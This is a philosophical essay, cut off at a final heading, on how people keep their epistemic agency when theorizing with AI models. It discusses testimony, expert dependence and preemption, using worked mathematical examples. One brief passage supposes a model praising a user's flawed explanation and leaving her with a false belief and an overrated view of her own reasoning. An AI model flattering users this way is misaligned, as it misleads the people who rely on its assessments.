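# Preserving human epistemic agency when people theorize with AI systems

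## Epistemic agency and what people ask of a model when they theorize with it

Epistemic agency is a person's capacity to form, test and revise beliefs in response to reasons they can assess, and to direct their own inquiry. A juror exercises it when weighing two witnesses against each other, as does a chemist who drops a hypothesis after a failed experiment and tries another. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with responsibility, asking whether it makes sense to blame people for what they believe. It has become a practical concern now that people work out theories, proofs and arguments in conversation with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Here, "model" means either such a system or an agent built on one, which is a program that lets the system carry out tasks with tools. "Joint theorizing" means a person and a model developing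 a theory, proof, explanation or argument together over many exchanges.

According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the best models of late 2026 are better than people at solving open mathematical problems, and in a few months models, or people working closely with them, have solved dozens of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, as the mathematician Litt recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026).

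Anyone who refused to rely on such systems at all would therefore give up a great deal. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, puts the personal gain at around 50 percent, and reports that many people now find it almost impossible to do without them. But a person can also rely on a model so heavily that little of the thinking is theirs. How much reliance is too much depends on what epistemic agency is, and some philosophers doubt that it exists.

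### The doubt that belief is up to us

Agency seems to involve choosing, and nobody can simply choose a belief. Someone offered a thousand pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain may say that it is, but they will not believe it. Sceptics add that a belief is a state, more like being tall than like running. If that is right, people do not exercise agency in believing and are not responsible for their beliefs.

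Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, starts instead from the fact that people criticize one another's beliefs. Those criticized defend themselves with reasons, rather than dismissing the criticism as they would if someone blamed them for their height. Simion takes this as much better evidence that people are responsible for their beliefs than the sceptic has for the opposite. Belief may be a state, but so is sitting in a chair, which is up to the sitter in a way that height is not. She also points out that epistemic agency extends beyond belief to asserting, judging and inquiring, which are as much a person's own doing as any ordinary action. Joint theorizing consists largely of these activities.

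Several philosophers, including Conor McHugh, Pamela Hieronymi and Jennifer Lackey, hold that epistemic agency requires a capacity to respond to reasons, not a power to choose one's beliefs. Unlike a thermometer, a person who changes her mind on seeing new data has this capacity. This view answers the worry that people lack epistemic agency because they cannot believe at will, since someone who cannot believe whatever she likes may still be able to follow the evidence.

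Simion accepts most of this but disagrees about when people *exercise* their agency. If a belief or assertion counted as an exercise of agency only when it did respond to reasons, a liar's assertions would not be exercises of his agency, which would excuse him too easily. On her account, a person exercises epistemic agency whenever norms of belief and evidence apply to what she is doing and nothing obstructs her capacity to respond to the reasons they generate. She may exercise it well or badly. Obstruction can come from the situation, as when a piano virtuoso is under water, or from the person's condition, as when interrogators wear down a suspect until he confesses falsely. People can also obstruct themselves, and then the failure is still theirs, as with Simion's example of a sexist whose prejudice stops him from taking in what a woman with expertise tells him.

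Her cases come from police interrogation and prejudice, but they also apply to conversations with a model. A user who has the time and skill to read an answer but pastes it in unread is exercising her agency badly. Another user may reason carefully from a reference that the model made up. On Simion's account, this second user exercises her agency fully, and the bad evidence leads her to a false belief.

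A user's surroundings can also make it hard to use a capacity that is intact. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) describes a woman named Claire who grew up among racists and later learns that science does not support the belief she inherited from them. She is free to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder if her feeds and search results keep returning views like her own, or correlations that seem to support them. Coeckelbergh compares this effect to a supermarket layout that steers shoppers without removing any products. His examples come mainly from social media, and it would take empirical evidence to show whether an assistant that always has a finished answer ready has a similar effect.

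### Why thinking for oneself can be the worse choice

If people do have this capacity, the next question is how much of their thinking they should do alone. Kant made "think for oneself" one of his maxims for avoiding error. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, calls this a romantic ideal and argues that anyone who lived by it would end up less rational.

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief based on reasons that someone or something else has but the believer lacks. It usually works through testimony, where the believer takes someone's saying that something is so as a reason to believe it. Hardwig asks whether such a belief has warrant, the philosophers' term for whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold and can make it knowledge if it is also true.

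Hardwig imagines an expert, A, who has good reasons to believe some proposition p, for instance that a certain drug does not cure cancer. A layperson, B, has none of those reasons but has good reasons to think that A has done the inquiry needed to justify believing p. Hardwig says that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B could never have done the research, cannot judge its quality, and would not understand it if A explained. If such beliefs were not rational, he argues, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and people would, strangely, become less rational as their society learned more.

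B could perhaps escape this dependence on one question by reading up on the subject, and Hardwig grants that people can choose where to be independent. But a person who tried this on every question would have beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Asking about A's reputation doesn't make B independent either, since B must then trust another expert, C, about A. B can raise objections, but judging whether an objection is any good takes training that B lacks, so B may have to concede that an objection fails while it still seems good to him. This is the hardest part of Hardwig's view to accept, and it will be familiar to anyone who has argued with a model with more expertise in the field than they have.

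Hardwig still leaves the layperson some work. B may reasonably refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that A is lying, has a stake in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgment or admit that his belief has no rational basis. All of this work concerns the source, so B never has to evaluate the case for p.

This point applies to experts as well as amateurs. Hardwig's best example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy light produces a rare kind of particle. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then divided the analysis, and the West Coast group alone put in about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. The analysis yielded 47 events of the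 kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Anyone who repeated all the work alone would have finished long after it was obsolete.

Mathematicians also build, with some care, on proofs they have not gone through, even though a single reader could in principle check them. In an abstract in the Diversity Reading List (a catalogue of philosophy texts), Andersen and colleagues argue that mathematicians have much to gain from waiting until several experts have checked a proof before relying on it without checking it themselves.

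### Whether B has any evidence

Hardwig makes a stronger claim than he needs when he says that B has good reasons for believing p but no *evidence* for p. He argues that learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for p, and that a chain of people citing one another has to end with someone who has examined the evidence.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it, arguing that if B has good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p, then B has evidence for p. Almassi also thinks the thesis is hard to reconcile with Hardwig's own picture of science, and Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, explains why. If scientists mostly rely on each other's testimony, and testimony is not evidence, then in very many cases the expert who asserts p has no evidence for it. But B's trust in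 the expert was supposed to be rational because the expert has evidence.

Moretti adds an argument from probability. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and K the claim that the expert has strong evidence for p. Count E as evidence for p if learning E should raise B's confidence in p, which in symbols is Pr(p | E) > Pr(p). Three conditions are enough to guarantee this:

- hearing the assertion makes it more likely that the expert has strong evidence: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K);
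- the expert's having strong evidence makes p more likely: Pr(p | K) > Pr(p);
- once B knows whether the expert has strong evidence, hearing the assertion as well does not make p less likely.

In ordinary cases in mathematics and the natural sciences, all three hold. (Moretti sets the social sciences aside because a famous economist who predicts a crash may help to cause one.) In an invented example, B gives K a 30 percent chance before hearing the expert and a 90 percent chance afterward. Whatever the expert asserts, p is 95 percent likely if K is true and 40 percent likely if K is false. B's confidence in p should then rise from 56.5 percent to 89.5 percent, so what the expert said seems clearly to count as evidence for p.

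Moretti suggests a reply on Hardwig's behalf, which is that testimony adds nothing to the evidence held by the *community*. Moretti thinks this saves the thesis only by making it much less interesting. The point is still useful, because if a hundred people believe a lemma because the same model produced it, their agreement gives nobody a further reason to believe it. On the main dispute, though, Almassi is right, and Hardwig loses little by it. Hardwig notes in a footnote that most of his paper still holds so long as B's reasons depend on A's, whatever one calls them.

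### What agency requires instead

Epistemic agency must be compatible with dependence, since otherwise the 99 physicists had none. It is better judged by *how* a person depends on a source. She should have some reason to rely on this source for this sort of question, and she should be able to stop relying on it when that reason no longer holds. The inquiry should also remain hers, meaning that she picks the question and decides what would count as an answer.

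Even this is harder than it looks, since Hardwig concedes that laypeople who question an expert will catch only the more obvious quacks. His layperson also wants only to know whether a claim is true, whereas someone developing a theory hopes to add to what is known. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends the old ideal of independent judgment for people who serve as experts, and a person theorizing with a model is often trying to become one, if only on a narrow question. The mathematician Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that choosing the question falls to people however good the machines become, because which theorems are worth having is a judgment about what people value.

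Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, suggest making the standard concrete by asking which operation people have delegated to a model, under what constraints, and where checking and responsibility remain. Their reason is that human knowledge has always relied on testimony, instruments and archives. In joint theorizing, these questions apply to at least four operations.

### Four kinds of contribution

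Imagine a user, Ines, who marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the pieces into which the lines cut the disc. One point gives 1 piece. Two points give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Ines conjectures that n points always give 2^(n−1) pieces. She has an explanation, too: the lines from each new point cut every existing piece in two. She types all this into a model and asks for an assessment. (The problem is an old one with a known answer, so anyone with a pencil can check what follows.)

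The reply opens with the *factual claim* that, if no three lines cross at the same spot, six points give 31 pieces, one fewer than the 32 Ines expected. If she believes this because the model produced it, she is treating the output as testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's output can be testimony.

Then comes an *argument*. Start with the whole disc, which is 1 piece, and draw the lines one at a time. Each new line adds one piece, plus one more for every line it crosses inside the circle. Any two points determine a line, and any four determine exactly one crossing. So, writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k points out of n,

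pieces = 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4).

For six points that is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. Ines can go through these steps herself, and if she follows them all, her belief no longer depends on trusting the model.

The reply also proposes that Ines count crossings, or equivalently sets of four points, instead of pieces. This proposal is a *concept or framing*, which is neither true nor false but changes what she will notice and what she asks next, such as why the doubling stops after five points.

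The reply ends with a verdict on her own idea. Her explanation fails even in the cases where her numbers are right. When she adds the third point, both of its lines fall on the same side of the first line, so that side breaks into three pieces and the other stays whole. This makes four pieces in all, double the previous total.

These contributions can go wrong in different ways. Ines can test the claim about six points by drawing them, but if she spaces them evenly, the three longest lines will meet in the middle and she will count 30 regions. She might then decide that the model was wrong because she missed the purpose of the proviso. A poor framing could waste weeks of her time without her ever coming across anything false. If the reply had praised her explanation, she would have come away with a mistaken belief about circles and too high an opinion of her own reasoning.

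In longer projects, human and AI contributions become hard to separate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks which open problems AI has solved, declined to credit AI with one result that people and a model had reached jointly. One human author had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human reasoning and the AI's. Another recalled that people had made some of the most important decisions. If even the participants cannot reconstruct afterwards who contributed what, a user who wants to know what she is taking on trust would do better to keep track during the conversation.

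## Whether a model's word can justify a belief

Suppose that Ines, who was counting the pieces of a circle, is now working on functions and needs a lemma, a small result used to prove a larger one. Her function is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, including both end points, and she wants to know that its values stay within some bound. She asks for help, and the whole reply is "this lemma follows by compactness". Compactness is a property of some sets that lets mathematicians replace infinitely many conditions with finitely many. Ines has heard of it but has never used it. Is she now justified in believing the lemma, and does it matter whether the reply came from a colleague or a model?

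Moretti's probability argument shows that an expert's assertion can be evidence. Philosophers of testimony disagree about what Ines must already have before she may rely on such an assertion, and the argument doesn't settle that question.

### Evidence that the speaker is reliable

Reductionists, whose view goes back to Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Any reason she has to think the claim is false or unlikely to be true, called a "defeater", must be one she can answer. On this view, testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. Ines, for example, hears the sentence, remembers that this colleague is usually right about such things, and infers that the lemma holds.

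Their best argument is that a weaker standard would excuse gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a random blogger. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt the blogger, but believing the post would still be irresponsible.

Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Such evidence seems hard to collect without circular reasoning, since checking one person's testimony usually means relying on someone else's. Local reductionists require only evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Critics object that even this requirement is too strict, because a traveller seems right to follow a stranger's directions to her hotel, and a three-year-old seems right to believe his parents, though neither has checked the speaker's record.

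The colleague passes the local test if Ines has seen him get similar things right. A model can pass it in the same way, because the test doesn't require a human speaker. But a published benchmark score is itself testimony, so it helps Ines only if she has independent grounds for trusting its publisher. If she is a beginner who cannot confirm any answers in this area herself, she is in much the same position as the three-year-old.

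### A default right to believe

Non-reductionists think a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker tells her unless she has reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century defender of the view, compared testimony with perception, which people trust without first proving that it is reliable.

Tyler Burge compares relying on another person's word with relying on memory. By line 40 of a proof, a mathematician relies on her memory of having established line 3, but "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of the proof. Memory just keeps the earlier result available. Burge thinks that understanding another person's words can work the same way, as a "purely preservative" process. In a passage that Malmgren quotes in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, he writes that such a process "constitutes no element in a justification". He calls the hearer's warrant an entitlement. People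 can have an entitlement without being able to cite reasons for their belief, according to *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

C. A. J. Coady has a different argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls an argument from the comprehensibility of testimony. If a community's reports had no connection to the facts, an outsider could never work out what its words meant. So anyone who understands a language already has some reason to think its speakers' reports are often true.

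If the sentence comes from her colleague, then, Ines may believe it unless something is amiss, and if he has a proof, his warrant carries over to her. Neither argument works as well for a model. Warrant can carry over only if the source has it, and the model may have worked through a proof before producing the sentence, or may have produced it because lemmas like this one usually do follow by compactness. Ines sees the same five words either way. Burge does extend his view to some computers. He thinks that people may accept the output of the program that Appel and Haken used to prove the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map) without first gathering evidence that the program is reliable. But Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case their program was checking and how, and nobody can do that for a language model.

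Coady's argument is also weaker when applied to a model, because it concerns a whole language and the people who speak it. A model trained on their text learns words that got their meaning partly from true reports, but that doesn't make any particular output true. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes the related point that a model inherits the products of people's testimony without gaining the standing of a testifier.

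Jennifer Lackey's story of the alien notebook is a good counterexample to non-reductionism. Someone walking home sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt or believe the report, and it would be odd to believe it. Someone who had never heard of language models would be in a similar position when first using one. But most users know that models can produce false claims in confident prose. That knowledge is a defeater, and to outweigh it Ines needs evidence that this model is reliable on this sort of question. So in practice non-reductionists should require nearly the same evidence from her as reductionists do.

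### Giving one's word

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* distinguishes believing a statement from believing the speaker. If Ines overheard her colleague muttering about compactness in his sleep, his words might be evidence for the lemma. When he tells her the lemma is true, he also takes responsibility for its truth. Moran, developing an idea of Angus Ross, thinks this gives her a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, a position philosophers call the assurance view.

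The best support for it is how people respond when someone challenges a belief. If a member of a seminar doubts the lemma, Ines can refer the doubter to her colleague, who is then obliged to prove it or retract it. She couldn't do that if he had only said it in his sleep.

Moran accepts the objection that a confident fool can give his word as readily as an expert. On his account, the speaker's assurance provides a reason for belief, but whether it is a good reason depends on background conditions, including whether the speaker is sincere and has done the work that his claim requires.

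When a model tells Ines that this lemma holds, it may well produce a proof or a correction if she asks. But nobody, including the company that built the model, has given her their word that the lemma is true.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, turn this absence into a general argument. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something commits the speaker. Someone who claims that an object is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and defend the claim with reasons. The speaker is also committed to acting accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but is not going to grab a favourite toy and run, and so has said the words without grasping what they mean.

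Sparrow and Flenady add the premise, common in AI ethics, that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. Their own reason is that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse, and nobody could tell whether a thing resembling a filing cabinet felt any. If this premise and the earlier one hold, machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for the machine. They call this the testimony gap.

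Sparrow and Flenady illustrate this with Brandom's parrot, whose trainer has taught it to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby because the squawks correlate with the colour, but she is using the parrot as a measuring instrument, not taking its word. Sparrow and Flenady think people miss the likeness between AI outputs and squawks because someone has usually vouched for a machine before other people use it. If the person who vouched for it is challenged, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse.

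Sparrow and Flenady are right that nobody can hold a present-day model responsible for what it says, but "worthless" is too strong. Their own parrot's squawk raises the probability that something red is nearby, which is enough to make it evidence in Moretti's sense, whether or not anyone is responsible for it. They could reply that whoever noticed the correlation is now vouching for the parrot. They do allow that long observation by a person of sound judgment can be enough, even if she cannot explain how the machine works. But then Ines can vouch for the model herself. She can still learn from the model despite the gap, but because of it, she owes her readers the defence that a colleague could otherwise have given if she puts the lemma in a paper.

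Part of the argument is also out of date. In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured, but note that it could not stop at a red light. An agent built on a model can now report a fault in a program and then repair it. It therefore has some of the practical ability to act on its reports that the two-year-old lacked, though this doesn't make it responsible.

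### Whether models assert anything

Philosophers who put less weight on responsibility are readier to treat outputs as assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes to judge them by their function, without attributing beliefs or intentions to the system. If a chatbot with no access to tracking data outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday", that is an unjustified assertion, because users will take it as informed. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes a point about users: people who rely on a model's outputs as evidence have already given them some standing, and cannot then exempt whole subjects from the usual practices of challenge and correction. (The subject it has in mind is what models output about their own inner states.)

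At the other extreme, Ruyant treats chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, he limits this account to systems whose training involves no direct input from the world. The account therefore fits less well when developers train a model by running the code it writes or checking its proofs.

Ines can leave this dispute open, because automated station announcements can be reliable without being assertions. Elizabeth Fricker calls them "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements when nobody is. Yet, as Freiman (2024) notes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, she also holds that finding out the voice is automated does not take away a hearer's basis for believing it.

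### Instrument, new category or stand-in for a person

Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives a false result, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, not the computer. He therefore separates beliefs based on testimony from beliefs based on an instrument's read-out. Ernest Sosa explains how relying on an instrument becomes reasonable. The more someone uses it successfully, the more support she has for its reliability, until she takes that reliability for granted. On this approach, Ines should treat the model's statement "this lemma follows by compactness" as an instrument's read-out, and base her trust in it on how well the model has worked for her before.

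Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories of instruments were made for devices with needles and lights. To assess a belief based on a fuel gauge, one examines the causal chain from the tank to the gauge, or the driver's eyesight, whereas with a chatbot one wants to examine what the sentence says. He also doesn't want to call the output testimony, because most philosophers require a testifier to have intentions, be answerable for what they say and be the kind of thing one can trust. He therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based belief", for beliefs that people get from a non-human source in ordinary language.

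In his later paper, Freiman adds the notion of "AI-testimony". To count as AI-testimony, an output must be generated by an AI with no other human directly involved, it must state or imply a proposition, and receiving it must be like receiving testimony from a person. If the proposition is also true, Freiman counts the user as knowing it. That can't be right as it stands, because none of these conditions requires the model to be reliable. A lucky guess would give Ines knowledge of the lemma.

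In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that new categories such as AI-testimony do little to help people decide what to believe. They can also misclassify cases. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in one of them. The professor realizes that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. This might not count as AI-testimony because the student chose the essay, though it looks like a central case.

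Bell proposes instead that we reason about a model *as if* it were a human testifier, without attributing intentions to it. This works when whatever determines whether we should believe a person has a counterpart in the model, and no known difference between the two undermines the comparison. To decide whether to believe her colleague, Ines would ask how good he is at this kind of mathematics, how often he has been right, and whether he tends to humour her. She can ask the same things about a model.

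Bell discusses Amber Ross's attempt to turn Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert into conditions for deferring to an AI system whose workings nobody can explain. One of Hardwig's conditions is that the layperson has not done the reasoning herself. Bell considers a simple translation of this condition, that no person or more transparent system has performed the task. Bell finds it too lax because it would let people defer on tasks they could do with almost no effort. The remedy is to return to the human case and look for what the translation left out.

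Bell concedes that the method helps little with questions about a model's internal make-up, such as what training it needs before its outputs can justify belief. The method also cannot supply the assurance that Moran describes, because the model only stands in for someone who could give it. It is still the most useful of the three proposals for Ines. With a bare claim like this one, though, she should do much the same as if she were treating the model as an instrument, and find out how often it is right about such things.

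### When the reply contains an argument

The instrument view is even harder to defend if Ines asks for the proof. Suppose the model gives the following proof. Because the function is continuous, every point from 0 to 1 has an open interval around it on which the function is bounded. These intervals cover everything from 0 to 1, and by compactness, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. The function never exceeds the largest of the bounds on those intervals.

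Ines can assess the reasons in this proof for herself, as with the circle, whereas a fuel gauge shows only a reading. The proof would be correct even if its source had produced it by accident, without understanding it.

Conversely, a model's good track record does not make a bad argument valid. Suppose the model gave the same reasoning for the interval *without* the point 0. The function 1/x is continuous there, but it grows without limit as x approaches 0. Each point still has its small interval, but no finite number of them covers everything down to 0, so the compactness step fails. Ines can reject the argument immediately, whatever she thinks of the model.

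Sparrow and Flenady might object that a model's squawks have no content, so she has no argument to follow. But she can read the steps, adopt them as her own claims and answer for them, which Sparrow and Flenady want a person to do anyway.

The instrument view still applies to whatever Ines cannot assess. In the correct proof, she may be trusting that the interval with its end points *is* compact, which is itself a theorem. If a proof runs to a hundred pages on a subject she has never studied, she can only treat the whole proof like an instrument reading, and her best reason to believe the conclusion is that this model's proofs on such subjects usually hold up. In intermediate cases, a step looks fine to her only because she lacks the training to see the gap.

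### Whether a model only passes on what people already know

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models reliably transmit information that people have already justified, and that their performance is only as good as their training data. On this view, even when a model gives a good argument, the justification originally came from people.

A model may merely be passing on a human justification for the lemma about bounded functions, which is standard in analysis textbooks. But models have now solved many open problems, and nobody had justified those theorems before, so there was no justification to pass on. The definitions and earlier theorems did come from people, but human mathematicians also build on other people's work, and nobody concludes that they merely pass it on.

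Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, are more sceptical than Hila. They describe a model's text as a random walk from word to word, in which true and false continuations have the same status. On their account, an output matches the facts only when the probabilities happen to match them or when outside mechanisms constrain the output. That account makes long new proofs very hard to explain, since a single wrong step can invalidate one. How a text was produced also doesn't settle whether the proof in it is valid.

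Hila's second claim, that a new hypothesis from a model counts as knowledge only once people have validated it and can explain it, holds up better. Hila contrasts someone who accepts the existence of transfinite numbers (sizes of infinite collections) because the proof has a good reputation with someone who has worked through the proof. Only the second person has what Hila calls reflective knowledge. The distinction is useful, but it concerns the reader of a proof and is no evidence that the model has only passed something on. Like Hardwig, Hila accepts that people must hold most of their beliefs as the first person does, and asks them to evaluate their sources when they do.

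A model can now produce a theorem whose proof nobody has yet followed. When people trust a human proof, they normally rely, directly or through others, on at least one person who has followed the reasoning. A proof-checking program can confirm that every step of a formal proof is valid, but somebody still has to read the proof to understand why the theorem is true.

### What Ines needs in practice

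Defenders of all these accounts could agree on most of what Ines should do. To believe the lemma on the strength of one sentence, she needs evidence that this model is usually right about such questions. Reductionists ask for that evidence directly. Non-reductionists require it to outweigh the well-known fact that models make errors confidently. Even Moran, who would say that no one has given her an assurance, thinks that an assurance is only as good as the knowledge behind it. The sentence's fluency and confident tone are not evidence on any of these views.

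If she lacks such evidence, or if a lot depends on the lemma, she can ask for the argument and go through it, noting any step she takes on trust. She should drop the lemma if a counterexample turns up. If she gives the lemma to someone else, she is responsible for defending it, however she came to believe it.

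## How much weight to give a model against one's own reasons

Ines may have good evidence that a model is usually right and still think it is wrong this time. Suppose she is deciding whether each of 100 infinite series converges (its terms add up to a finite total) or diverges (they don't). She writes down her own answer before looking at the model's. She knows from earlier exercises with an answer key that she gets about 70 percent of such questions right and the model about 90 percent. For 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, she writes "converges" because the terms shrink toward zero. The model answers "diverges" without explanation.

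Philosophers disagree about what she should now do with her reason. On one view, called preemption, an authority's verdict should replace her own reasons on the question. On the total evidence view, she should weigh the verdict together with her own reasons.

### Letting the verdict replace one's reasons

Linda Zagzebski, the best-known defender of preemption, adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone much better placed than oneself to find the truth about some subject. Zagzebski holds that when such a person believes something, I have a reason to believe it too, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). I still have my other reasons, but she compares them to those of a driver at a red light, who knows that she is in a hurry but does not weigh her hurry against the law.

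Raz's main argument concerns track records. He imagines someone who first makes up her own mind and then, where the authority disagrees, gives its verdict some extra weight. If this changes her mind, she errs only as often as the authority does, but if it doesn't, she errs more often, so she would do better to accept its verdict every time.

Ines's figures show how much holding out costs. Assume that her errors are independent of the model's, so that her getting a series wrong makes it neither more nor less likely that the model does. On average, the 100 series then divide like this:

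| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Ines wrong** | 27 | 3 |

Ines and the model disagree about 34 series, and the model is right about 27, or 79 percent. If Ines always sides with the model, she gets 90 correct answers, compared with 80 if she sticks to her own answer on a random half of the 34.

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that this shows at most that Ines should always follow the model. Ines could do that without setting her own reasons aside if the model's answer always outweighed them. In this example it always does, by 27 to 7. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will therefore give the same 100 answers as someone who sets their own reasons aside, and Raz's argument works only against people who give an authority too little weight.

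Lackey also points out that some policies do better than always following the model. Suppose Ines knows a few of the series well, and on those she is right 95 percent of the time while the model is right 90 percent of the time. When they disagree about one of those series, she is right about 68 percent of the time, so she should trust her own judgment there and follow the model on all the others. A defender of preemption can reply that the model is not an authority for her on the series she knows well. But she can only apply this exception if she keeps track of how good her own reasons are.

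### Verdicts that look absurd

In Lackey's best-known objection, a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything else she knows about men and women, it is rational for her to believe him. Zagzebski discusses a milder case, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient recognizes the advice as crazy because of what she knows about pills, which she was supposed to set aside.

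In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. He compares preemption to learning that red lamps are shining on some objects that look red. Their looking red is then no reason to think they are red, and even a vivid red can't show that the lamps are off. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support a piece of evidence gave.

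Grundmann's own solution is that an authority preempts only reasons from within its field. A layperson may still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and what she knows about other experts' views. In one of his examples, five friends split a restaurant bill of €242, and one of them calculates in his head that each owes €450. The others can reject this without redoing the division, since nobody's share can be larger than the whole bill. Ines can often test a model's answer this way.

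But he denies that looking absurd is itself a reason to reject a verdict. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet in studies about 85 percent of people refuse. Similarly, the first million terms of Ines's series add up to only about 14.4, so "diverges" looks wrong to her. If she rejected answers for looking wrong, she would reject this one, which is correct because the total eventually passes every number.

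Grundmann accepts that his view has an unwelcome consequence. If the patient lives in an isolated community and cannot find out what other doctors would prescribe, it would be rational for her to believe that she should take the pills, although he allows that so much may be at stake that she needs a second opinion. But the patient knows what it would be like to swallow more than one pill every second, and it is strange to give that knowledge no weight because the doctor knows more medicine. Worsnip observes in *Deference to Experts* that such cases count more against deferring to one expert than against deferring to a broad consensus. One model's answer is more like a single doctor's opinion than a broad consensus.

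### When the authority already agrees

Preemption also has odd results when a person and an authority agree, as Jäger argued earlier in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose Ines has a good proof that a series converges, and the model gives the same answer. Under preemption, she should stop basing her belief on the proof and base it only on the model's answer. Jäger calls this unhinging a belief from a proper basis, and thinks it leaves her worse off.

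Katherine Dormandy puts a similar objection in terms of probability. Let *a* be the fact that an authority believes p, and let *r* be a separate reason to believe p. Dormandy argues that the two together can support p better than *a* does alone:

Pr(p | a and r) > Pr(p | a).

Ines's own opinion can serve as *r*. If she knows only the model's answer, she should be 90 percent confident in it. She and the model agree about 66 series and are right about 63 of them, so when they agree she should be about 95 percent confident. When they disagree, she should still side with the model, but with only 79 percent confidence. Someone who preempted would be 90 percent confident every time. She would get as many answers right as Ines, but she couldn't tell which were more likely to be wrong.

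Defenders of preemption reply that this counts the same evidence twice, because an authority has usually taken the layperson's reasons into account already. Constantin and Grundmann base their version of preemption on this point in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that learning what an authority believes gives a layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence better than she can, which undercuts that evidence. Grundmann gives the example of Sara, a pupil who hears that, according to Einstein, it isn't true that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience seems to contradict this, but Einstein knew all about such experience. If she adjusts his conclusion to fit her experience, she only moves away from a better judgment.

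Whether they are right about Ines depends on whether her opinion contains any information that the model's answer doesn't already reflect. If her errors are independent of the model's, it does. Suppose instead that she and the model tend to be misled by the same features, so that she is wrong about three-quarters of the series that it gets wrong. Their overall scores are still 70 and 90. They now agree about 75 series and disagree about 25, and the model is right 90 percent of the time in both groups. Once Ines knows the model's answer, her own opinion adds no information, and preemption gives exactly the right confidence. She can't learn which of these situations she is in from a general theory of authority, and would have to compare her errors with the model's.

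Jäger doubts that laypeople can usually assume an authority has considered their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route that crossed one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough, told him to go another way, and set off without explaining. Bocheński followed without knowing whether the instructor had thought of his reasons. Ines can at least type her reason into the conversation and ask again. But if the model then agrees with her, this may only be because she has shown what she believes.

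A layperson can sometimes check an expert's claim by looking. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible and a layperson can't see it in a clear sky, Constantin and Grundmann say she may trust her eyes, because the question no longer falls within the astronomer's authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose this authority even if the layperson did see the comet. That is an odd way to describe a successful prediction, but both sides agree that she may use what she sees. Ines could do the same when she drew six points on a circle and counted the pieces.

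### Which answers to check

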